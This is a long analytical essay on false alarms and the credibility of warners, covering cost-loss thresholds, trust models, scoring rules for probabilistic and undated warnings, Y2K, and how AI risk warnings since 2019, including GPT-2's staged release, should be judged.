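When protection costs almost nothing, the alarm threshold is about 58%. For Aesop's villagers, who pay $60 to prevent a $600 loss, it is 59% instead of 10%, the ratio of cost to loss.

| Policy | Share who obey | False-alarm ratio | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | None | None | $300 |
| Warn above 10% | 10% | 45% | $276 |
| Warn above 59% | 59% | 21% | $199 |
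| Warn above 10%, with everyone obeying | 100% | 45% | $57 |

Raising the threshold recovers only about a third of what the villagers lose through disobedience. They would gain far more from learning to accept false alarms.

Roulston and Smith also consider a milder intolerance of false alarms, with q = w^0.2. If the cost-loss ratio is 1%, a forecaster who warns at 1% gets 40% of people to obey. The best threshold is about 30%, which gets 79% to obey and halves the average cost. These gains depend on confident forecasts being common. When they are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold saves less than 5%.

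The United Kingdom's Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it. Their own figure of 58% is close but gives only weak support, because they derived it by assuming that q equals w, and they acknowledge that researchers know little about how compliance depends on the threshold.

### Floods and lost trust

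In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance depends on the warner's threshold, so a run of bad luck doesn't affect it. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, let trust change with each outcome in a simulated town that faces floods. In their main version, a correct warning raises trust by 0.1, a miss or a false alarm lowers it by 0.1, and a correct silence leaves it unchanged. Trust then affects how much damage a flood does after a warning:

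preparedness = ½ × memory of past floods + ½ × trust

share of damage that remains = 0.2^preparedness

Suppose memory is 0.4 and trust is 0.8, so preparedness is 0.6. A flood with a warning then does 38% of the damage it would do without one. Four false alarms lower trust to 0.4. If memory hasn't changed, that figure rises to 53% for the same flood.

Sawada and colleagues ran 1,000-year flood simulations with different warning thresholds. When they left out trust and made protection free, the best threshold was close to zero because false alarms cost nothing. When they included trust, the best threshold was fairly high even though protection was still free, because each false alarm reduced trust and so increased the damage from later floods. The best threshold was higher still when a false alarm lowered trust by 0.8 and a miss lowered it by only 0.1.

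The threshold mattered more in towns with high flood defences, where floods were rare and forecasters therefore had few chances to win back trust with a correct warning. It also mattered more when forecasts were inaccurate. When forecasts were accurate, the best threshold depended more on whether people lost more trust over false alarms or over misses. Sawada and colleagues recommend improving accuracy first, then adjusting the threshold to protect trust.

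The flood model's rule for trust is much harsher than Bayes' rule because it doesn't raise trust when a source is correctly silent. If a hazard comes in 1% of periods, a source with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate raises more than five false alarms for every hit. That source would lose trust under the flood model, although its warnings are still worth obeying for anyone whose threshold for acting is a 10% chance of the hazard.

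Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data don't fully support their trust rule. PreventionWeb's summary of the research, *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, adds that forecasters' thresholds may show that forecasters believe in the cry-wolf effect, but not that the effect exists.

### Stating the probability instead

Any single threshold will be wrong for some people, because their costs and losses differ. Roulston and Smith therefore recommend that forecasters issue only probabilities and let each person decide when to act. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) compared probabilities with plain recommendations in a laboratory game. "Equivocate" in the title means stating a probability.

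In one experiment, 240 students at an American university each played 100 rounds. In each round, a student could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens for half of the students and 25 for the rest. The chance of a loss varied from round to round but averaged 50%. Some students saw the probability, some saw only advice to pay or take the risk, some saw both and some saw neither. The advice followed the cost-loss rule, so students who cared only about their average earnings should have obeyed it every time.

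Students who knew only the 50% average should have paid for protection when it cost 25 tokens and taken the risk when it cost 75. The table separates forecasts that supported these choices from those that justified changing them.

| What students saw | Right choice when the default was best, at 75 / 25 tokens | Right choice when a change was best, at 75 / 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% / 70% | 22% / 28% |
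| Advice only | 86% / 87% | 62% / 68% |
| Probability only | 81% / 78% | 88% / 94% |
| Both | 83% / 83% | 82% / 91% |

When protection was expensive, students' default was not to pay for it. They paid after only 62% of plain warnings, compared with 88% of equivalent probabilities, even though about seven in eight of those warnings should have been correct if the probabilities were evenly spread. When protection was cheap, their default was to pay, and they were just as reluctant to follow an all-clear given without a probability. They seem to have needed more persuasion to abandon their default, whether that meant paying for protection or going without it.

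Bolton and Katok found that past errors also made students less likely to follow forecasts that called for a change. They estimated that each error lowered the odds of following one by about 5% when students saw a probability and 9% when they saw only advice. But their count of errors included misses as well as false alarms. With evenly spread probabilities, a student facing expensive protection would typically see about 28 misses and only three false alarms. The result is therefore better evidence that errors in general damage credibility than that false alarms do so specifically.

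A second experiment, with 118 students, tested whether explaining how the advice worked could replace stating the probability. The explanation weakened the effect of past errors but didn't significantly increase compliance. Adding the probability significantly increased compliance when a change was best. A warner that has to give clear instructions, such as an order to evacuate, would do well to state the probability too.

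A warner can exaggerate even when it states a probability. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models a platform that is penalized when its forecasts don't match how often events occur. If the penalty is small, customers respond less to the forecasts. If it is large, the platform can do as well as if it could commit in advance to a rule for issuing them. But accurate probabilities can still hide information. The source that wanted as much action as possible could announce "25%" in its 40 warning periods and "0%" in the other 60. Both figures would be correct, but the audience would still protect itself unnecessarily 30 times.

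## Does one warner's false alarm discredit the others?

Even if a warner sets a sensible threshold and states its probabilities, audiences may ignore it because others have raised false alarms before. They seldom know much about each warner, so they judge a new one partly by the group it seems to belong to. Economists call such beliefs about a group its collective reputation.

### How newcomers inherit distrust

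*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, final version 1996) models how a group's past affects trust in each member. Its main example is corruption, but the reasoning applies wherever people see individual records imperfectly. An official would have no reason to behave well if clients knew nothing of his past, and clients who knew all of it could ignore the group.

In each period, a client meets an official and decides whether to trust him with an important job. Some officials are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of future trust. The client may find out that an official has cheated before but can't tell how long he has been in the job.

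Suppose 30% of officials are always honest, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists. A tenth of all officials leave after each period, new ones replace them, and clients discover a cheat's past half the time. As long as the opportunists behave, an official with no known offence has a 94% chance of behaving honestly. Then one exceptional temptation leads every opportunist to cheat. They keep cheating afterwards because, in this version of the model, clients are as likely to find out about an official who has cheated once as about one who has cheated ten times. In the next period, an official with no known offence has at most a 53% chance of behaving honestly.

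If clients insist on 80%, they won't trust a clean record again until the tenth period, even if every new opportunist behaves perfectly. A newcomer can't prove that he is new, so he faces nine periods of suspicion. Suppose cheating earns him $30 a period, trust is worth $100 a period, and he values each period at 85% of the one before. Cheating during those nine periods is worth $154 to him, and the trust he loses later is worth at most $77, so he cheats too. The next newcomers then face the same suspicion, and the officials never recover their reputation, even if a crackdown keeps everyone honest for a single period.

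A new warner in a discredited field may likewise see little reward for checking its evidence carefully. But the permanent collapse in Tirole's model occurs only if some members are opportunists, and a field whose members had made honest mistakes could recover as its record improved.

*The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) studies how a group's reputation moves when conditions change. In Levin's model, a good record earns a member more extra trust when the group has a good reputation. Suppose half of a group's members are capable, and 20% of the others have good records by luck. If 80% of the capable members have good records, a member with a good record has an 80% chance of being capable, and a member with a bad record has a 20% chance. If only 40% do, the chances are 67% and 43%. A good record then earns less extra trust, so members have less reason to work for one. Levin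 gives the example of malpractice suits, which hurt a doctor badly if patients think that only the least attentive doctors face them, but much less if patients think that suits are common.

When Levin lets the cost of good work rise and fall, a well-regarded group can keep its reputation through bad conditions, while a poorly regarded one may need costs to fall sharply before its members make an effort. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Economics of Collective Brands* that a shared name gives customers more information about past quality, which can encourage firms too small to build a reputation alone, but it also tempts members to free-ride on the others.

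### How alike are the warners?

Distrust can spread between warners even if none of them is dishonest. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each warner's precision is drawn from a group distribution, and the audience is unsure about both. One warner's failures therefore change what the audience believes about the others.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal warn of the same kind of hazard. As in the starting case of the two-type model, the audience gives each warner even odds of being good (right 10% of the time) or poor (right 0.1%) and uses a threshold of 1%. The share of good warners is either 90% or 10% in a similar group, and either 60% or 40% in a varied group. In each case, the audience considers the two shares equally likely.

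As in that case, the audience stops responding to Ada after 23 false alarms in a row, when its trust in her has fallen to 8%. Ben has not yet issued a warning.

| | Similar group | Varied group |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Ben before Ada's false alarms | 50% | 50% |
| Trust in Ben afterwards | 23% | 48% |
| Chance that Ben's first warning comes true | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Consecutive false alarms after which to stop heeding Ben | 11 | 22 |

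The calculation follows a simple rule:

change in trust in Ben = similarity × change in trust in Ada

Similarity here is how much more the audience would trust Ben if it knew Ada was good than if it knew she was poor. It is 82% minus 18%, or 0.64, in the similar group, and 52% minus 48%, or 0.04, in the varied one. Trust in Ben falls by the similarity times the 42-point fall in trust in Ada, which is about 27 points in the similar group and less than two in the varied one.

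Ben's first warning is worth obeying in both groups. An audience that ignored him as readily as it ignores Ada would be assuming that all members of a group are equally reliable. But in the similar group, if Ben's first 11 warnings also prove false, the audience should stop heeding Cal after only seven false warnings. A correct warning from Ada would also raise trust in Ben. If her 24th warning came true before he had issued any, trust in him would rise to 76%.

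### Ten false alarms or one?

The example assumes that Ada and Ben make separate mistakes. If ten forecasters use the same flood model and it overstates the rainfall, all ten will raise a false alarm on the same day. A common approximation for the number of independent tests that n warnings are worth is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between the warners' errors. Ten false alarms count as ten independent tests if r is zero, about 1.8 if r is one half, and one if the warners always fail together. A false alarm caused by a faulty model is strong evidence against anyone still using that model, but very weak evidence against a forecaster who relies on river gauges.

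The audience has to apply the same discount when warners agree. Two independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, would raise a 1% risk to 77%, but only to 15% if both were reading the same instrument. *The More the Scarier* (Sloan and Hare, 2008) found that adult Richardson's ground squirrels spent more of their time on the lookout when they heard two callers instead of one. That makes sense if each caller has seen the predator for itself, but less so if one is repeating the other.

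AI warnings raise the same question. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable". Two of the three had worked at the same company, and Hinton was responding to Hubinger's figure. An audience should count these as three separate judgements only if each person based theirs on different evidence.

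### The warnings that people hear about

Most people learn of warnings from the news, which covers some far more than others. Prospect points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made Coxon's and Hubinger's case in a 2014 book. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts the widely reported figure of more than 10% with a study in which 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%. It also mentions a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. Anyone who heard only one of these figures would have a poor idea of what forecasters think.

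This selection can damage the reputation of warners whom nobody reports. Suppose 100 people each issue one warning. Ten are loud and each have a 1% chance of being right, while 90 are careful and each have a 20% chance, so about 18% of all the warnings come true. If newspapers report all ten loud warnings and only five of the careful ones, about 7% of the reported warnings will come true. Someone who acts only on warnings with at least a 10% chance of coming true might then ignore the careful warners, although their warnings meet that threshold. Coverage could also make warners look better than they are, because reporters look for whoever predicted a disaster after it happens.

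Even a single warner's claims may deserve different amounts of trust. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon was well placed to describe what his colleagues thought but was speculating about other matters, and that the media rarely make this distinction.

### Can audiences tell warners apart?

Some animals can tell reliable warners from unreliable ones. Milius's *When ground squirrels cry badger* describes an experiment in which James Hare and Brent Atkins recorded the alarm calls of Richardson's ground squirrels. They played one squirrel's calls while wheeling a stuffed badger towards the colony, and another's with no badger in sight. By the tenth false alarm, the colony reacted to the second squirrel with less vigilance than usual. It still responded strongly to the first, even when the researchers left out the badger. The magpies that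 heard calls with and without a rubber snake made a similar distinction.

Vervet monkeys also distinguish between topics. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) report in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* that a monkey who repeatedly heard another's leopard alarm with no leopard nearby soon ignored it, but still responded strongly to the same individual's eagle alarm. But distrust carried over between two different-sounding calls that both signalled a neighbouring group.

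An unreliable caller doesn't always get less attention. *Reliability and the adaptive utility of discrimination among alarm callers* (Blumstein, Verneyre and Daniel, 2004) found that yellow-bellied marmots responded more to callers that were less reliable. This may be because a marmot needs to check for itself when it can't trust the caller.

Collins and colleagues also found that people judge the same claim differently depending on whether a nurse or a drug addict makes it. Yet some commentators extend their distrust of one warner to a whole group. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) treats AI insiders as unreliable because most of their predictions have been wrong. A columnist in The Spectator's *No sacred cows* goes further and links AI warnings to what he calls climate alarmism. That resembles a vervet ignoring eagle alarms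 because different callers gave false leopard alarms.

These are opinions, so they don't show how common such spillover is. Researchers could measure it by having people see one forecaster give a false alarm, then testing whether those people heed a second forecaster, while varying how similar the two seem.

### Do old predictions of doom count against new ones?

The broadest version of the argument groups today's AI warners with everyone who has ever predicted a technological catastrophe. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes prominent people who wrongly expected war to destroy civilisation. In 1979, for example, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving inescapably towards a strategic nuclear war. Mueller adds that people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity can claim to have been "90 percent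 right" if humanity survives.

Palladium's April 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* adds fears about pollution, overpopulation and global warming. It accepts that each prediction needs its own evaluation but argues that the predictions are so numerous, and spread in such similar ways, that they probably have a common cause.

Defenders of today's warners reply that most earlier technology panics lacked expert support or concerned much smaller harms. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel could drive passengers mad, but nobody seriously expected it to cause human extinction. Physicists rejected a 2008 lawsuit's claim that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Palladium's history supports part of this reply, since it finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse until after the First World War. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's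 always been like this!* dismisses most such fears but concedes that alarms from the people building the technology are new.

Warnings like those about AI aren't entirely new. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* notes that John von Neumann, who helped develop the atomic bomb, wrote an essay in 1955 called "Can we survive technology?" Nuclear war is the best precedent for the sceptics, because experts took it seriously and the feared harm was enormous.

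A fair comparison would select cases by a rule set before anyone looked at how they turned out. The rule might cover every warning of more than a million deaths that specialists published in a given century. It would have to include warnings that came true, such as experts' warnings of a new pandemic in the years before 2020, because people rarely remember these as panics. It should also leave out predictions if the period they cover hasn't ended.

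Some cases would still be hard to classify. Mueller's list includes a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Civilisation survived, but the war killed tens of millions of people. The Y2K computer bug caused little disruption on January 1, 2000, and people still dispute whether the warnings were exaggerated or the repairs worked.

The comparison should also count each hazard once, however many people warned of it. Mueller quotes six predictions, mostly about war between great powers. If the audience starts with a uniform prior and counts six failures, it will give the next such warning a 12.5% chance of coming true. If it counts them as one failure, it will give the warning a 33% chance. A uniform prior is very generous, since it gives the first warning a 50% chance. If the audience instead starts with α = 1 and β = 19, a 5% chance, six failures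 lower its estimate to 3.8% and one lowers it to 4.8%. With so few cases, the result depends mostly on the audience's prior.

How much earlier false alarms discredit AI researchers also depends on how much the researchers resemble earlier prophets. They would be similar if they shared a attraction to predicting apocalypse, and less similar if they had different evidence and expertise. In the varied group above, trust in a newcomer can't fall below 40%, however many others fail, because at least 40% of the members are good. In the similar group it can fall almost to 10%. Sceptics who cite failed predictions of nuclear war therefore need to show that AI researchers are prone to the same mistakes, and they can't do that by listing more failed predictions.

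## How can undated, conditional and probabilistic warnings be scored?

A tornado warning that covers one county for one hour is easy to score as right or wrong. Scoring is harder when the warner gives only a probability, a deadline years away, no deadline, or a condition such as "unless we act".

### Scoring a probability

Someone who gives a hazard a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, the warning is a false alarm, but the forecaster may still have been right about the odds. A scoring rule deals with this by turning the stated probability and the outcome into a penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits two popular rules to Brier (1950) and Good (1952):

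Brier penalty = (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
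| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The penalty for an unfulfilled 90% warning is 81 times that for an unfulfilled 10% warning under the Brier rule, and about 22 times under the logarithmic rule.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. Cruder rules, such as penalising the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, lack this property. Under that rule, someone who believed the chance was 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for stating 10% but only 0.10 for stating zero.

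Improper scoring rules can also reward alarmist forecasts. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products and five forecasters who predicted when each would break. Two forecasters had the same excellent information, but one always expected failures too soon. Two proper scores ranked the accurate forecaster first, while an improper "linear" score ranked the pessimistic one first.

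The choice between the two proper rules, Brier and logarithmic, matters for rare hazards. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true chance of one in ten. The 0% forecast has the lower expected Brier penalty, 0.100 against 0.1125. Under the logarithmic rule, a 0% forecast receives an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests using the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous, which is a reason to avoid it for catastrophes.

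The logarithmic rule also fits the Bayesian models. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if events are independent, adding logarithmic scores ranks forecasters by the probability each gave to the whole record. As in the two-type model, one quiet outcome does little harm to a warner who gave a low probability. If a sceptic said 1%, a quiet outcome lowers the odds that the warner is the better forecaster by only about 9% if the warner said 10%, but by about 90% if the warner said 90%.

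A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. Low probabilities take far longer to check than high ones. By the binomial formula, a calibrated forecaster has a 1% chance of seeing two 90% warnings in a row go unfulfilled. For 10% warnings, the chance of an unbroken run of unfulfilled warnings only drops below 5% when the run reaches 29.

Detecting exaggeration takes even longer. Suppose a forecaster's warnings come true half as often as claimed, and the audience wants an 80% chance of noticing this, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster. The audience needs seven warnings if the forecaster gives each one a 90% probability, but about 180 if the stated probability is 10%.

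Nobody will issue 180 independent warnings of a unique catastrophe, so an audience has to judge calibration mostly on the forecaster's more ordinary predictions. Calibration is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation, the pessimist beat a calibrated forecaster who had less information.

### Warnings whose time isn't up

If a warner gives a hazard a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and three years have passed without it, the warning has neither failed nor come true. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, meaning we know only that the event had not happened up to a certain time (Yanagisawa, 2023, *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*).

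*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) gives a general method. First convert the forecast into a forecast of what an observer could have seen so far, then score that in the ordinary way. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance r satisfies:

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9

This gives an r of about 1.05%. Under the warning, the chance of three quiet years is then 0.9 to the power of 3/10, or about 0.97, so seeing them is hardly any evidence against it. The logarithmic penalty so far is 0.032, three tenths of what it will be if all ten years are quiet.

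The result changes if the warner expects the risk to come early or late.

| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of three quiet years, 10% warning | Chance of three quiet years, 90% warning | What remains of the 10% for the last seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 91% | 13% | 1.3% |
| Stays the same | 97% | 50% | 7.1% |
| Doubles every year | 99.9% | 98% | 9.9% |

If nothing happens for ten years, a warner who expected the risk to double every year loses almost nothing in the first three years and takes about half of the total penalty in the tenth. The warner has to state this expectation at the start, because someone who explains after three quiet years that the danger was always going to come late may be making a new forecast. When a warner gave no timing, it is reasonable to assume a constant risk.

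Pending warnings also distort simple counts, because a warning can come true at any time before its deadline but can fail only when the deadline passes. Suppose 100 people each correctly warn that a different hazard has a 10% chance of occurring within ten years, and the risk is constant over that period. After three years, about three warnings will have come true, 97 will be pending and none will have failed. Counting only the settled warnings gives a precision of 100%, while counting the pending ones as failures gives 3%.

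Taggart and colleagues prove that a forecast of the mean time to an event can't be soundly scored before the event happens, because the mean depends on how long the wait might be after observation stops. The median doesn't have this problem, so "a 50% chance by 2040" is a better forecast to ask for than "I expect it in 2040, on average".

### Warnings without a date

"A wolf will come one day" can't be proved wrong, because it has no date. If the villagers gave credit for it, a shepherd could list every danger and collect praise for whichever happened first. A warning that fits every possible outcome should earn neither credit nor blame. The word "could" has the same effect as a missing date. In September 1999, a Senate panel said that computer failures in other countries could cause a mild economic downturn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study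 Finds*. Taken literally, that statement was consistent with either a downturn or no downturn.

An undated warning can lose credibility only if it implies some probability distribution over when the event will happen. Words such as "soon" imply one loosely, and actions can imply one more exactly. Suppose a shepherd refuses to name a date but pays $60 every year to protect sheep worth $600 to him. If he cares only about average costs, he must think the chance of an attack is at least 10% a year. By that estimate, the chance of ten years without an attack is at most 35%, so the villagers can count ten quiet years against his credibility.

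A warner who refuses to give a date may be honest. A geologist can know that a fault will slip without knowing when, but can usually still give a probability, such as 2% a year. Refusing to give even a wide range of dates is more suspicious. If 30% of well-informed warners and 80% of poorly informed ones would refuse, an audience that was 50% confident a warner was well informed should be only 27% confident after a refusal. If nobody can estimate the hazard's timing, both groups will refuse equally often, and the audience should infer nothing from a refusal.

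### "Unless we act"

A conditional warning predicts what will happen if people don't act. If they do act, the warning is untested, so it counts as neither a hit nor a false alarm when nothing happens. For example, when a terrorism alert passes without an attack, an observer can't tell from that alert alone whether precautions prevented an attack or the threat was exaggerated. The observer also needs cases where people didn't act.

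Warnings about the Y2K bug were conditional. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900, and experts warned of widespread failures unless organisations repaired their systems. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion, and January 1, 2000 brought only minor faults. In a later blog post, *Y2K*, the economist John Quiggin recalls that "everyone claimed victory".

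Computers repaired for the Year 2000 bug can't show what would have happened without repairs, but not everyone had prepared. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found in early 1999 that half of small and medium-sized businesses and over 90% of doctors' offices had not yet addressed the bug. That September, the committee named China, Russia and Italy among the likely trouble spots. Because it named them beforehand, critics can't be accused of choosing them to fit the result.

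*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, yet neither had serious trouble. Unprepared small firms and schools also had few problems. This surprised people who had worked on Y2K preparations, including a banker quoted in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*: "We expected there to be some significant blowouts."

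Defenders reply that the late starters did more than it seemed. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under UN auspices, reported that the cost of repairs fell from $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents later, and that early starters had already found out which machines were at risk. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, adds that multinational companies helped their host countries and that many operators had extra staff standing by. It also found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many. Such underreporting could have hidden small faults, but it could hardly have hidden a national blackout.

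The dispute depends on how much those late repairs achieved. Suppose the chance of major disruption in each of five unprepared countries was 50% if the bug was a serious threat and 2% if the sceptics were right. If the countries' outcomes were independent, no major disruption in any of the five would favour the sceptics by about 29 to one. If cheap, late repairs had cut the 50% to 10%, the same result would favour them by only 1.5 to one. Quiggin answers that borrowed knowledge couldn't have replaced the detailed checking of vast numbers of devices that the standard account called for. If it could have, he asks, why shouldn't Australia have waited too?

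Quiggin also treats the warning as partly testable before the deadline. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations' systems entered fiscal year 2000. Anyone who expected ten critical failures in all should therefore have expected 3.5 by the end of that year. Quiggin found no reports of any. If failures were independent, the probability of having none would have been about 3%. However, organisations were still making repairs that year, so this was not a clean test.

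Tests on unrepaired machines avoid that difficulty. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one plant to December 31, 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, all of which it considered critical, and found date faults in about three. Martyn Thomas (2017) cites both cases in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* as evidence that the danger was real. He had led Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat before 2000, so each had a record to defend. The Senate committee's report supports the sceptics on embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment. Forecasters had projected that 2% to 3% would fail, but testing in late 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%.

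The Y2K warnings deserve different verdicts. The warning about embedded chips was greatly exaggerated. The prediction of severe trouble in unprepared places mostly proved wrong where people had in fact done little, as in many small firms. The claim that large financial systems would have failed without repairs is mostly untested, though tests like Chrysler's make some serious failures plausible.

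### "Almost right" and other defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts over two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recorded the defences they gave when their forecasts failed, each of which is sometimes fair.

| Defence | Fair when | Unfair when |
|---|---|---|
| "My conditions never arose" | The forecast stated them | The expert adds them afterwards |
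| "An outside shock intervened" | Such shocks are rare, and this one plainly stopped the event | Such shocks are common enough that the forecast should have allowed for them |
| "I was almost right" | Independent evidence shows that the event came close | The expert can only imagine how it might have happened |
| "Only the timing was off" | The forecast left a good chance of a later date | The expert was nearly certain of the deadline |
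| "Nobody can predict such things" | The expert admitted this beforehand | The forecast was confident |
| "It was the right mistake to make" | The expert had openly set a low threshold because misses were costly | The expert had called the event probable |
| "Unlikely things happen" | The expert's other forecasts are well calibrated | The expert needs this excuse too often |

In 1995 Quebec voted against separation from Canada by 50.6% to 49.4%. Anyone who had predicted a vote to leave could fairly say that it was close, but the prediction was still wrong. A near miss is a reason to take the hazard more seriously, but it counts as a false alarm. Anyone who gives credit for being almost right should also mark down the people who predicted the correct result, since they were almost wrong. Tetlock's experts used such defences far more when they had been wrong than when they had been right.

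The timing defence is easy to check against a stated probability. Someone who gave a 50% chance of an event within ten years left a 50% chance that it would happen later or never, so an event in year 11 fits the forecast reasonably well. It fits less well if they said 90%, which left only 10% for later or never. They were still right about the danger, but a villager who moved the flock for ten years and then brought it back would have benefited little from the warning.

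### Six codes for a warning

A shepherd warns that a wolf will kill at least ten sheep by December 31 unless the village mends its fence. The table shows how an observer could code this warning in different circumstances.

| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The condition held and the event happened in time | The village left the fence broken and 12 sheep died |
| Partly fulfilled | The condition held, and a clearly smaller version of the event happened in time | The village left the fence broken and four sheep died |
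| Unfulfilled | The condition held and the period ended without the event | The village left the fence broken and no sheep died |
| Pending | The period hasn't ended and the event hasn't happened | It is October and the fence is still broken |
| Condition not met | People took the action that the warning called for | The village mended the fence in time |
| Not scorable | The warning gave no period or no event that anyone could check | The shepherd said only that wolves could be a problem one day |

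Coders should set the boundaries between codes before they look at outcomes, especially the smallest loss that counts as partial fulfillment. They should also record any stated probability beside the code, because unfulfilled 10% and 90% warnings get the same code but very different penalties.

The codes can greatly change a warner's apparent record. Suppose a warner has made 40 warnings, of which 4 were fulfilled, 3 were partly fulfilled, 8 were unfulfilled, 15 are pending, 4 had conditions that weren't met and 6 are not scorable. A critic who counts everything except a clear success as a failure gets a precision of 10%. If the periods of the 15 fulfilled, partly fulfilled and unfulfilled warnings have all ended, the defensible range is 27% to 47%, depending on whether partly fulfilled warnings count as failures or successes. Early successes should be left out of this figure until their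 periods end, or the count will repeat the error in the example where only three of a hundred warnings were settled. If the warner gave probabilities, a logarithmic score can include both early successes and pending warnings immediately.

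## What happened to the AI warnings made since 2019?

Of 14 prominent AI warnings made between February 2019 and November 2026, one has failed and none has plainly come true. Six are pending, five were too vague to score, and two were about what would happen without precautions that companies then took. Several of these verdicts are disputable, often because people remember a stronger claim than the one made.

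### Choosing the warnings

The sample is a hand-picked list of widely noticed warnings, so its failure rate can't be generalized to all AI warnings. It includes forecasts of very powerful AI from people who consider it dangerous. It leans heavily towards American companies and English-speaking researchers, and it leaves out most warnings about bias, fraud, copyright and weapons. A few claims come from later summaries, so their coding is less certain.

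The sample also leaves out calls for regulation, because someone can propose a precaution without predicting a disaster. People who accuse AI warners of crying wolf often cite these calls. In 2023, for example, a non-profit called The Future Society proposed audits and other strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released a model above that level and no catastrophe followed, so the limit looks too low in hindsight.

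Specific predictions of AI catastrophe that have since failed are hard to find. In late 2024, a request on Twitter for examples produced some fair criticisms but no clear case. In the best candidate, the protest group StopAI reportedly claimed that any model above 10²³ calculations risked rapid human extinction, then deleted the claim. The search is weak evidence that such predictions are rare, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them already worried about AI.

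### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It imagined people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It gave no date or probability for these harms and said it wasn't sure its decision was right.

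Later accounts made OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement sound stronger. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal for the company to publish the model, links the phrase "too dangerous to release" to media coverage. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) states that OpenAI itself declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but the phrase doesn't appear in the original announcement.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) set out a plan to release the full model within a few months, unless misuse or a partner's findings gave a reason to stop.

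OpenAI released the full model in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that the company couldn't know about every threat. Outside researchers had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. People rated the credibility of the model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead with the release.

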